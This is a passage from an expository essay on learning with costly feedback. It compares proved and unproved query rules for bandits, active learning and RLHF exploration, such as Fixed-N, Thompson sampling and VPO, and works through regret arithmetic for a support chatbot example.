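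The heuristic did less well on larger problems. Schulze and Evans tested it on Markov decision processes, in which an action affects both the current reward and the situation the learner faces next. Because m is hard to estimate there, they replaced it with a constant the user must tune, and they replaced the expected regret with a cruder upper limit on how much a better policy could gain. With one setting for all the problems, the adapted heuristic performed so poorly that they retuned it for each problem type. They left BAMCP++ and a simple rule that asks about every action a fixed number of times at the settings used for the random problems.

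| Average total reward | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost heuristic | Fixed number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

In the "fork" problems, the learner has only one real choice, either at the start of a sequence of steps or at the end. If the choice comes at the end, the earlier steps are unavoidable and asking about their rewards is a waste, whereas every reward after an early choice matters. BAMCP++ did best in the runs of 30 episodes, but it came last on the early fork with 50 episodes. That task has 250 steps, and Schulze and Evans had not increased the number of simulations to match, so the search covered much less of what could happen.

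The success of the fixed number of queries is a little suspicious because, as Schulze and Evans point out, all their rewards were successes or failures, so no action was much noisier than another, and the differences between actions were rarely very small. If some rewards varied far more than others, a good rule would have to query some actions many more times. The 2016 heuristic's poor results also need some qualification, since the version they tested lacked the original formula for m. Those results still show that the idea needs more work to transfer to new problems, which is a risk with any rule that nobody has derived from stated assumptions.

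### How low regret can go

Tucker and colleagues proved that no query rule can have worst-case regret below the order of c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Earlier work on related problems had already established the T^(2/3) factor.

In the proof, every arm is a fair coin except one, which lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2. The learner earns one unit for each head. After n paid observations, the probability of any event differs by at most ε√n between this problem and one in which all the coins are fair. Until n is around 1/ε², the learner therefore can't reliably tell which coin is biased. It has to either pay about c/ε² to find out or lose roughly Tε by playing the wrong coins. These two amounts are equal when ε = (c/T)^(1/3), and both are then c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With c = 1 and T = 10,000, the hardest ε is about 0.046 and the loss is on the order of 464 units.

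Under this bound, if judgements become eight times as expensive, the unavoidable loss only doubles, because a good rule buys a quarter as many of them. However, the bound's constant contains the factor K − 6, so the bound is positive only for more than six arms. It is therefore uninformative for Tucker and colleagues' own non-contextual experiments, which used two arms.

They also presented two rules with proofs. The first, Worth-it-Width, keeps a confidence interval for each arm and has two reasons to stop. It stops if one arm is confidently the best, or if the largest plausible gap is so small that choosing wrongly would cost less than finding out. The threshold for the second reason is

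w = (8c ln(2KT/δ)/T)^(1/3),

where δ is the permitted probability that the confidence intervals fail.

The second rule, Fixed-N, works with any standard bandit method whose regret after n observed rounds is at most C√n. It pays for the first n observations and none after that. If the average loss per round is no higher after the observations stop, which Tucker and colleagues assume, total regret is at most

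cn + TC/√n.

The first term is the cost of the observations and the second is the loss from imperfect choices. Their sum is smallest at n = (TC/2c)^(2/3), which gives regret of order c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Fixed-N therefore matches the lower bound in its dependence on c and T, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of observations doesn't depend on their results, so Fixed-N uses as many queries for two very different replies as for two similar ones.

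Their third rule, Delta Max Regret, has no regret bound. It multiplies an upper bound on the loss per round by the number of rounds left, and requests feedback if one more observation would reduce the product by more than c. It also considers only the next answer, but it avoids the problem described earlier because even an answer that can't change which reply is ahead narrows a confidence interval, and the rule gives that some value. The rule can also use context, for instance by requesting feedback about refunds but not about familiar password questions.

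In tests with two arms, c = 1 and horizons from 1,000 to 100,000, Delta Max Regret always did at least as well as Worth-it-Width, and much better when the gap was small. Neither it nor the 2016 heuristic was always better. The heuristic committed earlier and was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm. That mattered little when the gap was small or the horizon short, but Delta Max Regret did better as either increased. When Tucker and colleagues varied the query cost, Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width did better than the heuristic at costs up to 1 and worse at higher costs. They had set α to 0.1. By the rough calculation above, a larger α would have made the heuristic commit later and less often to the wrong arm, so this setting may partly explain why it committed early.

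Delta Max Regret also did well on real data recording which articles visitors clicked on Yahoo's front page. With query costs of 0.01 and 0.1, it earned as much as a regression model trained on all the data without query costs. Fixed-N did worse because it requested more labels than it needed.

The theory still contributed to these results. The unproved rule came from reinterpreting the proof for Fixed-N, which is the special case of that rule with C/√n as the upper bound on the loss per round. Tucker and colleagues also tested Worth-it-Width without its second stopping condition. The shortened rule did about as well when the gap was large. It did considerably worse when observations were expensive and the gap was small, as the theory would suggest.

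### What loose constants cost

Fixed-N has the best possible rate in c and T, but its constant makes it a poor choice for a small operator. For the UCB method that Tucker and colleagues used, C = 8√(K ln(KT/δ)). With two arms, 10,000 rounds, c = 1 and δ = 0.05:

- KT/δ is 400,000, and its logarithm is about 12.9.
- C is 8 × √25.8, or about 40.6.
- n is (10,000 × 40.6/2)^(2/3), or about 3,450.

Fixed-N would thus spend about 3,450 units on judgements for the chatbot, even though always sending the worse reply would lose only 1,000. Judging each reply 100 times would give an expected regret of about 280. If C were 1, the formula would give about 290 observations, a twelfth as many. Keeping C unchanged but allowing the confidence intervals to fail half the time, as Tucker and colleagues did in their experiments, lowers the number only to about 3,240.

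The guarantee is uninformative in this case because it bounds total regret at about 10,400 units, while a learner that never asks for feedback can lose at most 10,000, even if one reply always works and the other never does.

The same problem appeared when Tucker and colleagues reran the small experiment of Schulze and Evans. At a horizon of 30 and a query cost of 0.5, the Fixed-N formula requires about 80 observations, so the rule queries in every round. With their usual settings, all the rules except the 2016 heuristic and BAMCP++ scored below chance. Delta Max Regret and Fixed-N became competitive only when Tucker and colleagues raised δ far above its usual value, to 50 and 250. Since δ is supposed to be a probability, the proof does not cover these values, and the proved rule was then working as a heuristic.

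Proofs don't have to be this wasteful, however. Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, study almost the same decision, in which a learner pays for each sample, stops when it likes and then recommends one arm. The operator's choice for 10,000 customers fits their model if one divides the query cost by the horizon and ignores the customers served during sampling. For two arms, their rule limits the number of samples per arm to

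(3/2e) × (σT/c)^(2/3),

where σ measures the noise and is at most ½ for success-or-failure rewards. With c = 1 and T = 10,000, the limit is about 160 per arm, or 320 in total, and the rule can stop earlier if one arm is clearly better. Its worst-case guarantee is about 710 units. No rule can guarantee less than about 79, so there is still a factor of nine between the two, but 710 is at least a figure that an operator could use.

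The two analyses also differ greatly on how small a gap in success rates must be before it is not worth resolving. With these numbers and δ = 0.05, the threshold w in Worth-it-Width is about 0.22, so the rule can settle for either reply while their success rates might still differ by 22 percentage points. Harding and Kandasamy's lower bound changes at a gap of about three percentage points. Below that, guessing without any samples is within a factor of two of the best worst-case result for that gap. Harding and Kandasamy ran 100,000 simulations per setting at a price that corresponds to this example. Their rule did well at every gap they tried, while each rule with a fixed budget or a fixed confidence level did badly over some range of gaps.

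### Unequal prices and matching bounds

So far every observation has cost the same. In practice a judge can check a short factual reply in seconds but may need an hour for a legal argument. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) lets each arm have its own query cost and lets similar arms have similar rewards, so observing one arm provides evidence about another.

They first prove that for every query rule, there is a two-phase rule whose expected regret is no higher on any problem. The two-phase rule asks in every round up to some point, then plays a single arm without asking again. Krueger and colleagues had argued informally for the same pattern, and Tucker and colleagues had shown that a rule never resumes asking if its decision whether to ask is a fixed function of what it has observed. The new theorem also covers rules that ask at random times, such as the one that asks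 with probability 1/t, which neither earlier argument covers.

The proof replaces any rule with one that buys all its judgements at the start. Suppose the original rule buys 200 judgements scattered through the run and sends reply B to 10% of the 9,800 customers whose exchanges nobody judges. The replacement simulates the original rule, but buys all 200 judgements first. It then picks at random one of the 9,800 replies that the original rule would have sent unjudged, and sends that reply to everyone else. The chance of picking B is 10%, so the expected loss from the unjudged exchanges is 98 units under both rules. The replacement is riskier, since it loses 980 units one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The argument requires constant success rates, because otherwise early judgements would be less informative than later ones.

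To measure how hard a problem is, Schur and colleagues introduce the cost-adjusted information gain. The ordinary information gain of a set of arms is the most that T observations of those arms could reduce uncertainty about their rewards. The adjusted version goes through every price level v, takes the arms that cost at least v to observe, and adds up their information gains:

Γ(c) = ∫ γ({arms with cost ≥ v}) dv,

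where γ is the ordinary information gain and the integral runs from zero to the highest cost. Take two unrelated replies with costs of 1 and 5. Both count for the first unit of price and only the second counts for the next four, which gives (1 × 2) + (4 × 1) = 6. For unrelated arms, then, Γ(c) is at most the sum of the costs multiplied by a logarithmic factor. An analysis that charged the highest price for each arm would have used 10. If there is little left to learn about the expensive arms, the measure can be much smaller. Schur and colleagues construct a case in which it stays bounded however high the maximum cost goes.

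One of the paper's two algorithms, C3-GP, aims for a good worst case. It first observes the arms whose rewards are most uncertain. It then compares the arm with the best guaranteed reward against possible challengers, favoring those that are cheaper to observe, and commits when no challenger could improve on that arm by enough to justify its cost. Its regret is of order T^(2/3) × Γ(c)^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. When arms are unrelated and cost the same, this grows with K^(1/3), while the bounds of Tucker and colleagues grow with K^(2/3). For 50 arms, the factor is 3.7 instead of 13.6, before constants.

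GP-C-LUCB is for problems with clear differences between the arms. It repeatedly observes either the current leader or its strongest challenger, whichever is more uncertain, and stops when their confidence intervals barely overlap. For a fixed problem with a long enough horizon, its regret grows only logarithmically, up to further logarithmic factors. For the chatbot with c = 2 and standard confidence intervals, the theorem seems to apply only if the horizon is at least a couple of million customers.

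For independent arms, Schur and colleagues proved lower bounds that match both results up to constants and logarithmic factors. The worst-case bound holds for two or more arms, so it covers the small problems that the 2023 proof left out. The bound for a fixed problem says that the regret of any rule that does reasonably well on every problem is eventually at least

2σ² × ln T × [Σ (gap_i + c_i)/gap_i² + c_best/(smallest gap)²],

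where the sum is over the worse arms. The last term is the cost of checking the best arm. For the chatbot, with a gap of 0.1, a query cost of 2 and a noise variance of about a quarter, this is roughly 205 × ln T, or 1,890 units at T = 10,000. Judging each reply 100 times and committing has an expected regret of 480. Like the Lai–Robbins bound, this one holds only in the limit, so an operator with 10,000 customers should not treat 1,890 as a target.

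In simulations averaged over 30 runs, with 50 arms by default, both new algorithms had lower regret than Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width. Their regret rose only slightly when Schur and colleagues added more arms to the same space, since the arms became more alike. When one arm became much more expensive to observe, the regret of C3-GP hardly changed, while the other algorithms' regret increased. Both new algorithms also did better than Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width on a problem built from power-plant data, with query costs drawn at random between 1 and 5.

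These comparisons favour the new algorithms somewhat, because Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width were designed for equal prices and had to use the highest price for every arm. Worth-it-Width also ignored similarities between arms. More importantly, the experiments included neither the 2016 heuristic nor Delta Max Regret, the two rules that had done best in 2023. The experiments therefore show that the newer proved rules beat the older ones, but not whether a proved rule now beats the best heuristics.

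When arms are correlated, the upper bounds still hold but there is no matching lower bound. Schur and colleagues leave open whether Γ(c) is the right measure of difficulty in that case, because nobody has worked out how much can be learned about expensive arms from cheap observations. They conjecture that the effect is limited if costs vary smoothly, since similar arms would then have similar costs. The correlated case is the relevant one for many uses of human feedback, because replies written by one language model are likely to be correlated.

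## When rules without proofs fail, and when they turn out to be sound

The unproved rules for costly observations did well in tests, but only on a few problems. The more general reason to require guarantees is that a learner that controls its own evidence can make a permanent error and never detect it. Some well-known rules do fail in this way, though others that looked just as risky for decades turned out to be sound.

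### One unlucky trial

The support chatbot that dropped reply A after one failed trial followed a greedy rule, which always plays the arm with the best average so far. Suppose a greedy learner with free feedback tries two arms once each, and arm A succeeds with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.5. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails its trial and B succeeds, and the learner then plays B forever. Each later round loses 0.1 successes on average, so expected regret over T rounds is at least about 0.2 × 0.1 × T = 0.02T, or 200 successes over 10,000 rounds.

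The learner can also make this error more slowly. If both trials fail and it breaks ties at random, it keeps choosing at random until one arm succeeds, then stays with that arm forever. That arm is B about 45% of the time, which adds nine percentage points to the chance of getting stuck. Even with ten trials of each arm, the learner ends up on B forever at least 9% of the time, because A succeeds in four or fewer of its trials 17% of the time, and B's average can then stay above A's for good.

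As with the chatbot, thousands more results for B would look normal. The only warning in the records is that A has been tried just once. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, one failure still leaves a 25% chance that A succeeds more than half the time. Knowing for certain which arm was better would then add about 0.04 successes per round on average, or about 400 over the next 10,000 rounds, while a few more trials of A would lose a few successes at most. The error doesn't show up in the averages, and the greedy rule gets stuck because it ignores the trial counts, which show how little evidence there is about A.

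### Uncertainty sampling can miss a whole group

Uncertainty sampling, which asks about the cases a classifier is least sure of, can go wrong in much the same way. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, gives an example in which the cases lie along a line in four groups and the classifier has to choose a cutoff. To make it concrete, imagine a moderation tool that scores posts by how abusive their wording is and removes everything above the cutoff. From the lowest scores to the highest, the groups are:

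- harmless posts (45%)
- threats in polite language (5%), all of which break the rules
- rude posts (5%), of which the higher-scoring half break the rules
- open abuse (45%).

The tool starts with a small random sample of labelled posts. A sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no polite threats. In that case, the sample is mostly harmless posts and open abuse, and the tool puts its cutoff between them, among the rude posts. From then on it sends reviewers only posts near the cutoff, which are all rude. The reviewers' answers move the cutoff to the exact middle of the rude group.

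At that point the tool misclassifies only the polite threats, for an error rate of 5%. A cutoff just below the polite threats would wrongly remove only the acceptable rude posts, for an error rate of 2.5%. The tool never finds this better cutoff, even with unlimited labels, because it classifies polite threats as harmless with high confidence and so never requests a label for one. This makes the rule statistically inconsistent. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse for data with many dimensions, where such a group could be missed in more places.

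One fix is to keep every cutoff that the labels have not yet ruled out, instead of only the best one, and to ask for a label whenever these cutoffs disagree about a post. After the initial sample, the remaining cutoffs range from just above the harmless posts to just below the open abuse, so they disagree about polite threats and the tool asks about them. If no cutoff classifies every post correctly, the tool has to keep all those whose error is close to the lowest so far.

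This more cautious rule can still save many labels. In the bounds that Dasgupta reports, the saving for a very precise answer depends on the error rate of the best classifier. If that rate is 2.5%, the rule needs about 2.5% as many labels as random sampling, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proposed a different fix. For each new case, the learner chooses a probability p of asking for the label, and it counts each label it receives 1/p times. If 10,000 posts include about 500 polite threats and the moderation tool requests labels for one in ten of those threats, reviewers see about 50, and each counts as ten. The tool can then estimate that its current cutoff makes about 500 errors and that the lower one would make about 250.

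Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that this method finds the best classifier in any finite set, for any distribution of data, as long as p never falls below a fixed positive floor. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will save any labels. With a floor of 0.1, the bound allows up to 200 times as many labels as ordinary random sampling needs.

A second version has no floor and a much better bound. It sets p by how much the surviving classifiers' losses on the case could differ. The probability can fall to zero only when all the survivors would incur the same loss, so the label could not help choose between them. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this version needs at most a constant multiple of the labels that random sampling needs. In their experiments, two practical versions of importance weighting used substantially fewer labels without losing accuracy.

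### A little exploration may not be enough

A learner that explores occasionally can still fail in these ways. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, studied a model in which this happens. A series of people choose between two arms. Each person sees the results of everyone before them, then makes a fixed number of choices, m, in their own interest. One motivating example is people trying out prompts on an AI system and sharing what worked.

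Someone with several choices ahead has a reason to explore, because they can use what they learn. But Banihashem and colleagues proved that, for every problem of the type they studied and every fixed m, with positive probability the better arm is tried only a few times and then never again, so regret averaged over the prior grows linearly.

Suppose each person chooses between two arms three times. They expect arm 1 to succeed 60% of the time, and they initially consider every success rate for arm 2 equally likely. If arm 2 then fails twice, its estimated success rate drops to 25%, and even two successes in a row would raise it only to 50%. As long as arm 1 performs as expected, nobody has a reason to try arm 2 again, so its record never changes. If arm 2's true success rate is 70%, its first two tries both fail 9% of the time.

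The theorem covers only two arms and beta priors, a standard family, and its regret result assumes a small penalty for each try. Banihashem and colleagues also don't know how likely failure is when m is large, because their lower bound on its probability shrinks exponentially with m. If failure is rare enough, linear regret can be tiny in practice. For example, if failure happened once in 10,000 runs and lost 0.1 successes per round, the expected loss over 10,000 rounds would be a tenth of one success.

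However, the group does learn which arm is better if people care only about their best result and cannot skip a turn. After one success, a person has nothing more to gain, so they pick arms at random for their remaining turns, which gives everyone else information about both arms.

### Thompson sampling went 78 years without a regret proof

Despite these failures, a rule that nobody has proved sound may still be sound. W. R. Thompson proposed Thompson sampling, which acts on randomly drawn success rates, in 1933, and it was a heuristic for most of its history.

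In 2011, when theorists had shown only that Thompson sampling works in the limit, Chapelle and Li tested it in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*. In simulations with 10 and 100 arms, it had lower regret than a UCB rule, and its regret grew at close to the lowest rate that Lai and Robbins's bound allows. It also handled delays better, which is useful because human feedback often arrives in batches. When results arrived only once every 1,000 rounds, its regret over a million rounds was about 59,000, compared with 226,000 for the UCB rule. Chapelle and Li attribute this difference to Thompson sampling's randomness, since a deterministic rule that makes a bad choice repeats it until the next batch arrives.

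Chapelle and Li also tested the rule on choosing advertisements, using real users and ads but simulated clicks. The best setting of Thompson sampling had a regret of 3.72% in click-through rate, compared with 4.14% for the best UCB setting, 5.00% for purely greedy choice and 31.95% for random choice. Greedy choice did surprisingly well for a rule that can get permanently stuck. They suggest that the constant change in users and pages made it explore by accident.

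One of their results is a warning about judging rules by average performance. When they made the random draws less spread out, so that the rule explored less, average regret often fell, but regret became very large in some runs. The less exploratory version was worse on average in the long run, but a short series of tests could easily have favored it.

*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first logarithmic regret bound for Thompson sampling. The proof was difficult because Thompson sampling can rarely play the best arm for a while after some unlucky results. A UCB rule adds a bonus to arms with few plays, so it returns to them reliably. Thompson sampling returns to the best arm only when it draws a high enough success rate for that arm, so a proof has to show that the waits are short on average.

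The greedy example shows why they are. Suppose A has failed its only trial and B is known to succeed half the time. The chance of drawing a success rate above 0.5 for A is 25%, so Thompson sampling tries A again after about four rounds on average, whereas the greedy learner never does. If A has failed j times in a row, the average wait is about 2^(j+1) rounds. A fails 40% of the time, so the chance of such a run is 0.4^j. The product of the two, 2 × 0.8^j, shrinks as j grows because long runs of failures become rarer faster than the waits get longer. If A were worse than B, the product would grow instead, and the learner would rightly spend most of its time on B. The full proof must also cover records that mix successes and failures.

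The theorem would have been of little use to someone with 10,000 rounds to play. For two arms, the bound is of order (ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³. With a gap Δ of 0.1, the second term alone is 1,000 before constants, which is what a learner would lose by playing the worse arm in every round. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) added a bound of order √(NT ln T) for N arms that does not depend on the gap. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 430 before constants. Chapelle and Li's experiments had already provided better evidence about performance at practical horizons, but the proofs added assurance about problems that nobody had simulated.

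Lu and Van Roy introduced ensemble sampling in 2017 as an approximation to Thompson sampling for models too large to sample from exactly. The learner maintains several models trained on slightly different, randomly perturbed data, and in each round it picks one at random and acts as if that model were correct. The first published analysis contained an error, and later researchers supplied a valid proof. Until then, anyone relying on the published theorem would not have known that they had no more assurance than someone using a heuristic without a proof.

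These two cases are a biased sample, since people tell the story of Thompson sampling because it turned out well. Uncertainty sampling was also simple, popular and successful in early tests, but it is inconsistent. The lack of a proof is therefore weak evidence either way, and asking how a particular rule could fail is more useful.

### When greedy play succeeds

Slivkins and colleagues show exactly when the greedy rule succeeds, given some advance knowledge of how the arms' rewards are related. In each round, the rule finds the reward function that best fits the data, among those consistent with that knowledge, and plays the arm that would be best if that function were correct. It has sublinear regret from any starting data if and only if the problem is what they call self-identifiable, meaning that learning the true average reward of any worse arm is enough to establish that it isn't the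 best.

Suppose the learner knows that the success rates of A and B add up to 1.1. If it plays B for long enough, it finds that B succeeds half the time and can deduce that A succeeds 60% of the time. Playing the wrong arm reveals the mistake, so the learner switches to A. If the learner doesn't know the sum, the same two arms fail the condition, because A could still be worse than B.

However, the information has to be right. If the learner wrongly believes that the success rates add up to 0.9, it concludes from playing B that A succeeds only 40% of the time, and it stays with B. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that the learner considers the true reward function possible.

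Greedy play can fail even when the learner knows that the arms are related. Slivkins and colleagues showed that it fails on almost all linear bandits, in which an arm's reward is a weighted sum of its features. For example, suppose each reply to a customer can include a link, an apology, both, or neither. Including a feature adds its weight to the reply's reward, and leaving it out subtracts the same amount.

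| | Weight of link | Weight of apology | Link, no apology | Link and apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Learner's belief | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

A learner with these beliefs sends the link without an apology and gets exactly the 0.2 reward it predicted. It has no reason to add an apology, which would have doubled the reward.

Variety among customers can solve this problem. If the features of the available replies vary enough between customers, even a greedy learner sends replies with many combinations of features and can estimate each weight. This fits Chapelle and Li's explanation of why greedy choice did well with advertisements. The reward must still follow a simple formula such as a weighted sum. If we assume only that similar replies to similar customers have similar rewards, greedy choice usually fails even when customers vary.

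Slivkins and colleagues point out that any reasonable rule has sublinear regret when self-identifiability holds, because the problem is easy, so the greedy rule's success there doesn't make it especially good. Without self-identifiability, the greedy rule has a positive probability of getting stuck, but that probability may be very small. An operator can use the theorem to identify problems on which the greedy rule is unsafe in the long run, but still has to estimate how often the rule would get stuck.

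### Greedy sampling in RLHF

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that a greedy rule has logarithmic regret when a language model learns from preferences. This is surprising, given how often greedy play fails elsewhere. The explanation is that RLHF normally has a different objective, which includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training. The learner tries to maximize

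E[reward] − (1/η) × KL(policy, reference),

where the policy is the model's way of choosing replies, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far its replies have moved from those of the reference model. A larger η means a weaker penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(η × reward).

The exponential factor is always between 1 and exp(η), so no reply can become more than exp(η) times more or less likely than it was under the reference model. The greedy rule estimates the rewards from the comparisons so far and adopts the policy that would be best if the estimates were right. However bad the estimates are, the policy can still send every reply that the reference model can produce. With two equally likely replies and η = 1, a learner that estimates a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B still sends A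 27% of the time.

The algorithm also draws the second reply in every comparison directly from the reference model. It is greedy only in that it adds no uncertainty bonus to its estimates, and in practice it explores in every round.

The bound has a large constant. Wu and colleagues describe it in the main text as growing like exp(η), but the proof in their appendix gives a faster rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, regret is at most 4η × exp(2η + 1) times a logarithm and a measure of how complicated the possible reward functions are. For more general preferences, the constant contains a term in exp(9η).

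The table shows the Bradley–Terry constant for several penalties. For the last column, suppose two replies have rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and the reference model sends each half the time. The column gives the share of customers who would receive the worse reply under the best penalized policy.

| η | Penalty weight (1/η) | 4η × exp(2η + 1) | Share receiving the worse reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 48% |
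| 3 | 0.33 | 13,000 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 × 10^10 | 27% |
| 30 | 0.03 | 4 × 10^28 | 5% |

For example, with a fairly light penalty weight of 0.1, the constant is about 50 billion. Penalized regret cannot exceed 2 per comparison, so the bound is uninformative until the learner has made tens of billions of comparisons. The conventional method in Asghari and colleagues' experiment used 200,000 comparisons.

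With η = 1, the constant is small enough to be useful, but the objective is strange for an operator who wants customers to get the better reply. The best penalized policy sends the worse reply 48% of the time, yet it has no regret by Wu and colleagues' definition, which compares the learner with that same policy. The ordinary definition compares the learner with always sending the better reply, and by that standard the policy loses about 475 successes over 10,000 customers. A developer who uses the penalty to keep the model's language natural might prefer the first definition, while the operator of the support chatbot would probably prefer the second.

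The true dependence on η may be much milder. Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential factors are necessary. In their simulations with six possible replies, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus for uncertainty. They varied η only from 1 to 3, so the simulations provide little evidence about lighter penalties.

An unusual reply can also remain possible but be extremely rare. If the reference model produces an excellent answer once in a trillion attempts, then with η = 10 the trained model can produce it at most about once in 45 million, so the learner is unlikely ever to see it. This is not a failure under the theorem, because the best penalized policy would hardly ever produce that answer either.

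### What the sound rules have in common

Rules fail when they can permanently stop observing an option that might well be the best. The greedy rule can do this after one failed trial. Uncertainty sampling does it with any group of cases it is confident about, and people with only a few choices do it once those choices are too few to change their minds. Thompson sampling controls its own evidence as much as the greedy rule does but avoids permanent errors, so control alone doesn't cause them.

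Sound rules avoid this in different ways. Thompson sampling always has some chance of returning to an arm, depending on how uncertain the arm's success rate is. Importance weighting either maintains a minimum chance of asking or asks whenever the remaining candidates disagree. The penalty in RLHF keeps the reference model's replies in use. Greedy play, when it succeeds, does so because the results of one option reveal enough about the others.

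Giving up on an option forever can be reasonable. Judging 100 exchanges for each chatbot reply and then stopping leaves about a 7% chance of having chosen the wrong reply, which is acceptable for 10,000 customers. When queries cost money, a rule that never stops can be worse than one that occasionally stops too early. A good rule takes into account both the remaining doubt and the number of rounds ahead. The greedy learner does not, so it misses information worth about 400 successes that a few more trials would provide.

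An operator can often check this without a theorem, by looking for situations in which the rule would stop querying an option and estimating how likely that option is to be better. For the greedy rule, this takes a line or two of arithmetic. The check is much harder for a rule that queries where 100 reward models disagree. Those models are trained on the same answers and may share the same errors. If they all give polite threats the same wrong score, for example, the rule won't query them. The 100 models are also only a small sample of those that fit the data, so a proof that relies on considering every such model doesn't automatically apply.

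## What a proved bound can leave out

The last premise in the case for requiring guarantees is that a theorem can exclude errors that finitely many tests might miss. This holds only for the errors the theorem covers. The bound may be too large to be useful or may limit only the average loss, and sometimes the theorem is about a different algorithm from the one in use.

### Constants that grow exponentially

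VPO, an RLHF method, has a published regret bound of order √T. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) showed that it can still perform badly for an extremely long time, even with only three possible replies. How long depends on r_max, the largest reward the learner considers possible, and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

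In each round, VPO does the following:

1. It draws two replies from its current policy and asks a person which is better.
2. It picks a reward function that fits the answers so far, with a bonus for functions under which the best policy would greatly outperform a fixed "calibration policy". It needs this baseline because preferences show only differences between rewards.
3. It adopts the policy that would be best if that reward function were correct.

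In Li and Yan's example, reply 0 has a true reward of 1, and replies 1 and 2 have a true reward of 0. The reference model produces each reply a third of the time, and VPO starts with the same probabilities. The calibration policy produces reply 0 more than half the time.

There is a 4/9 chance that neither of the first two draws is reply 0. The feedback then compares only replies 1 and 2, so it doesn't constrain VPO's reward estimate for reply 0. The bonus is largest when the calibration policy has a low estimated reward, so VPO assigns a reward of zero to reply 0 and r_max to at least one of the others. Its new policy chooses reply 0 with probability at most 1/(2 + exp(r_max/β)). The next comparison will almost certainly leave out reply 0 too, and the estimate for reply 0 will stay at zero.

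With r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that probability is about 1 in 22,000. VPO draws two replies per round, so it has roughly a 1/e chance of missing reply 0 for another exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, or about 11,000. Multiplying by 4/9 gives 4/(9e), or about 16%. In every round until reply 0 appears, the value of VPO's policy is at least 1/2 below the best possible. An operator with 10,000 customers would therefore have at least a 16% chance of losing about 5,000 units or more.

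| Penalty weight β, with r_max = 1 | Rounds for which VPO can stay stuck |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 |
| 0.05 | 240 million |
| 0.02 | 3 × 10^21 |

Li and Yan note that the best penalty weights for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, were reportedly about 0.01 and 0.02.

VPO's regret bound still holds because it contains a factor that is exponential in quantities such as r_max/β. If that factor were exactly exp(10), the bound for 10,000 rounds would be about two million units, although the largest possible loss is about 10,000. Fixed-N collects too many labels because its analysis is loose, but no better analysis could remove the exponential factor from VPO's bound, because VPO can actually take exponentially long to recover.

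VPO gets stuck because it keeps collecting comparisons between replies 1 and 2, when the uncertainty is about how they compare with reply 0. The greedy RLHF rule that Wu and colleagues analysed would not get stuck here, since it draws the second reply in each comparison from the reference model, which produces reply 0 a third of the time.

Drawing one reply from a fixed policy can also fail. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference model almost always sends a bad reply with a reward of 0. It sends each of two better replies, with rewards of r_max and r_max − 2, with probability 1/κ. People nearly always prefer either of these to the bad reply, so the learner finds out that both are good but not which is better. With κ = 1,000 and r_max = 8, the learner has at least a 1/64 chance of staying at least 0.01 below the best value for 1,000 rounds. If the penalty is light, the actual loss is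 closer to 1 per round, because the learner sends the second-best reply half the time. Li and Yan argue that two other published methods, XPO and SELM, have this weakness.

The repaired rule compares a reply from the latest policy with one from the policy before it, and also replaces the fixed calibration policy with the latest policy. The standard of comparison therefore rises as the learner improves. The rule has a proved regret bound of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), in which the other factors are only polynomial. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 0.524, slightly worse than the 0.5 in VPO's bound. But if VPO's bound had an extra factor of exp(10) and the two were otherwise equal, VPO's would become smaller only after about 10^182 rounds, so comparing the methods by growth rate would lead to the wrong choice.

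The new bound has its own large constant, which includes at least the square of the number of possible replies. That is fine for an operator with three stock replies, but for a language model, the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. The theorem also assumes there are no prompts, and Li and Yan leave the extension to prompts for future work.

Theory is still useful, since Li and Yan found both the failure and the repair by trying to prove things. But simulating the first example would also have exposed the problem, because with β = 0.1, VPO has at least a 40% chance of still being stuck after 1,000 rounds.

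### Averages that hide rare, large losses

Most regret bounds limit the average loss. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2023) studied rules whose expected regret grows as slowly as Lai and Robbins's bound allows, including Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a UCB rule. For many kinds of continuous rewards, they proved that the chance of regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x, even when x is a sizable share of the most the learner could lose. Over 10,000 rounds, such a rule has very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the wrong arm most of the time.

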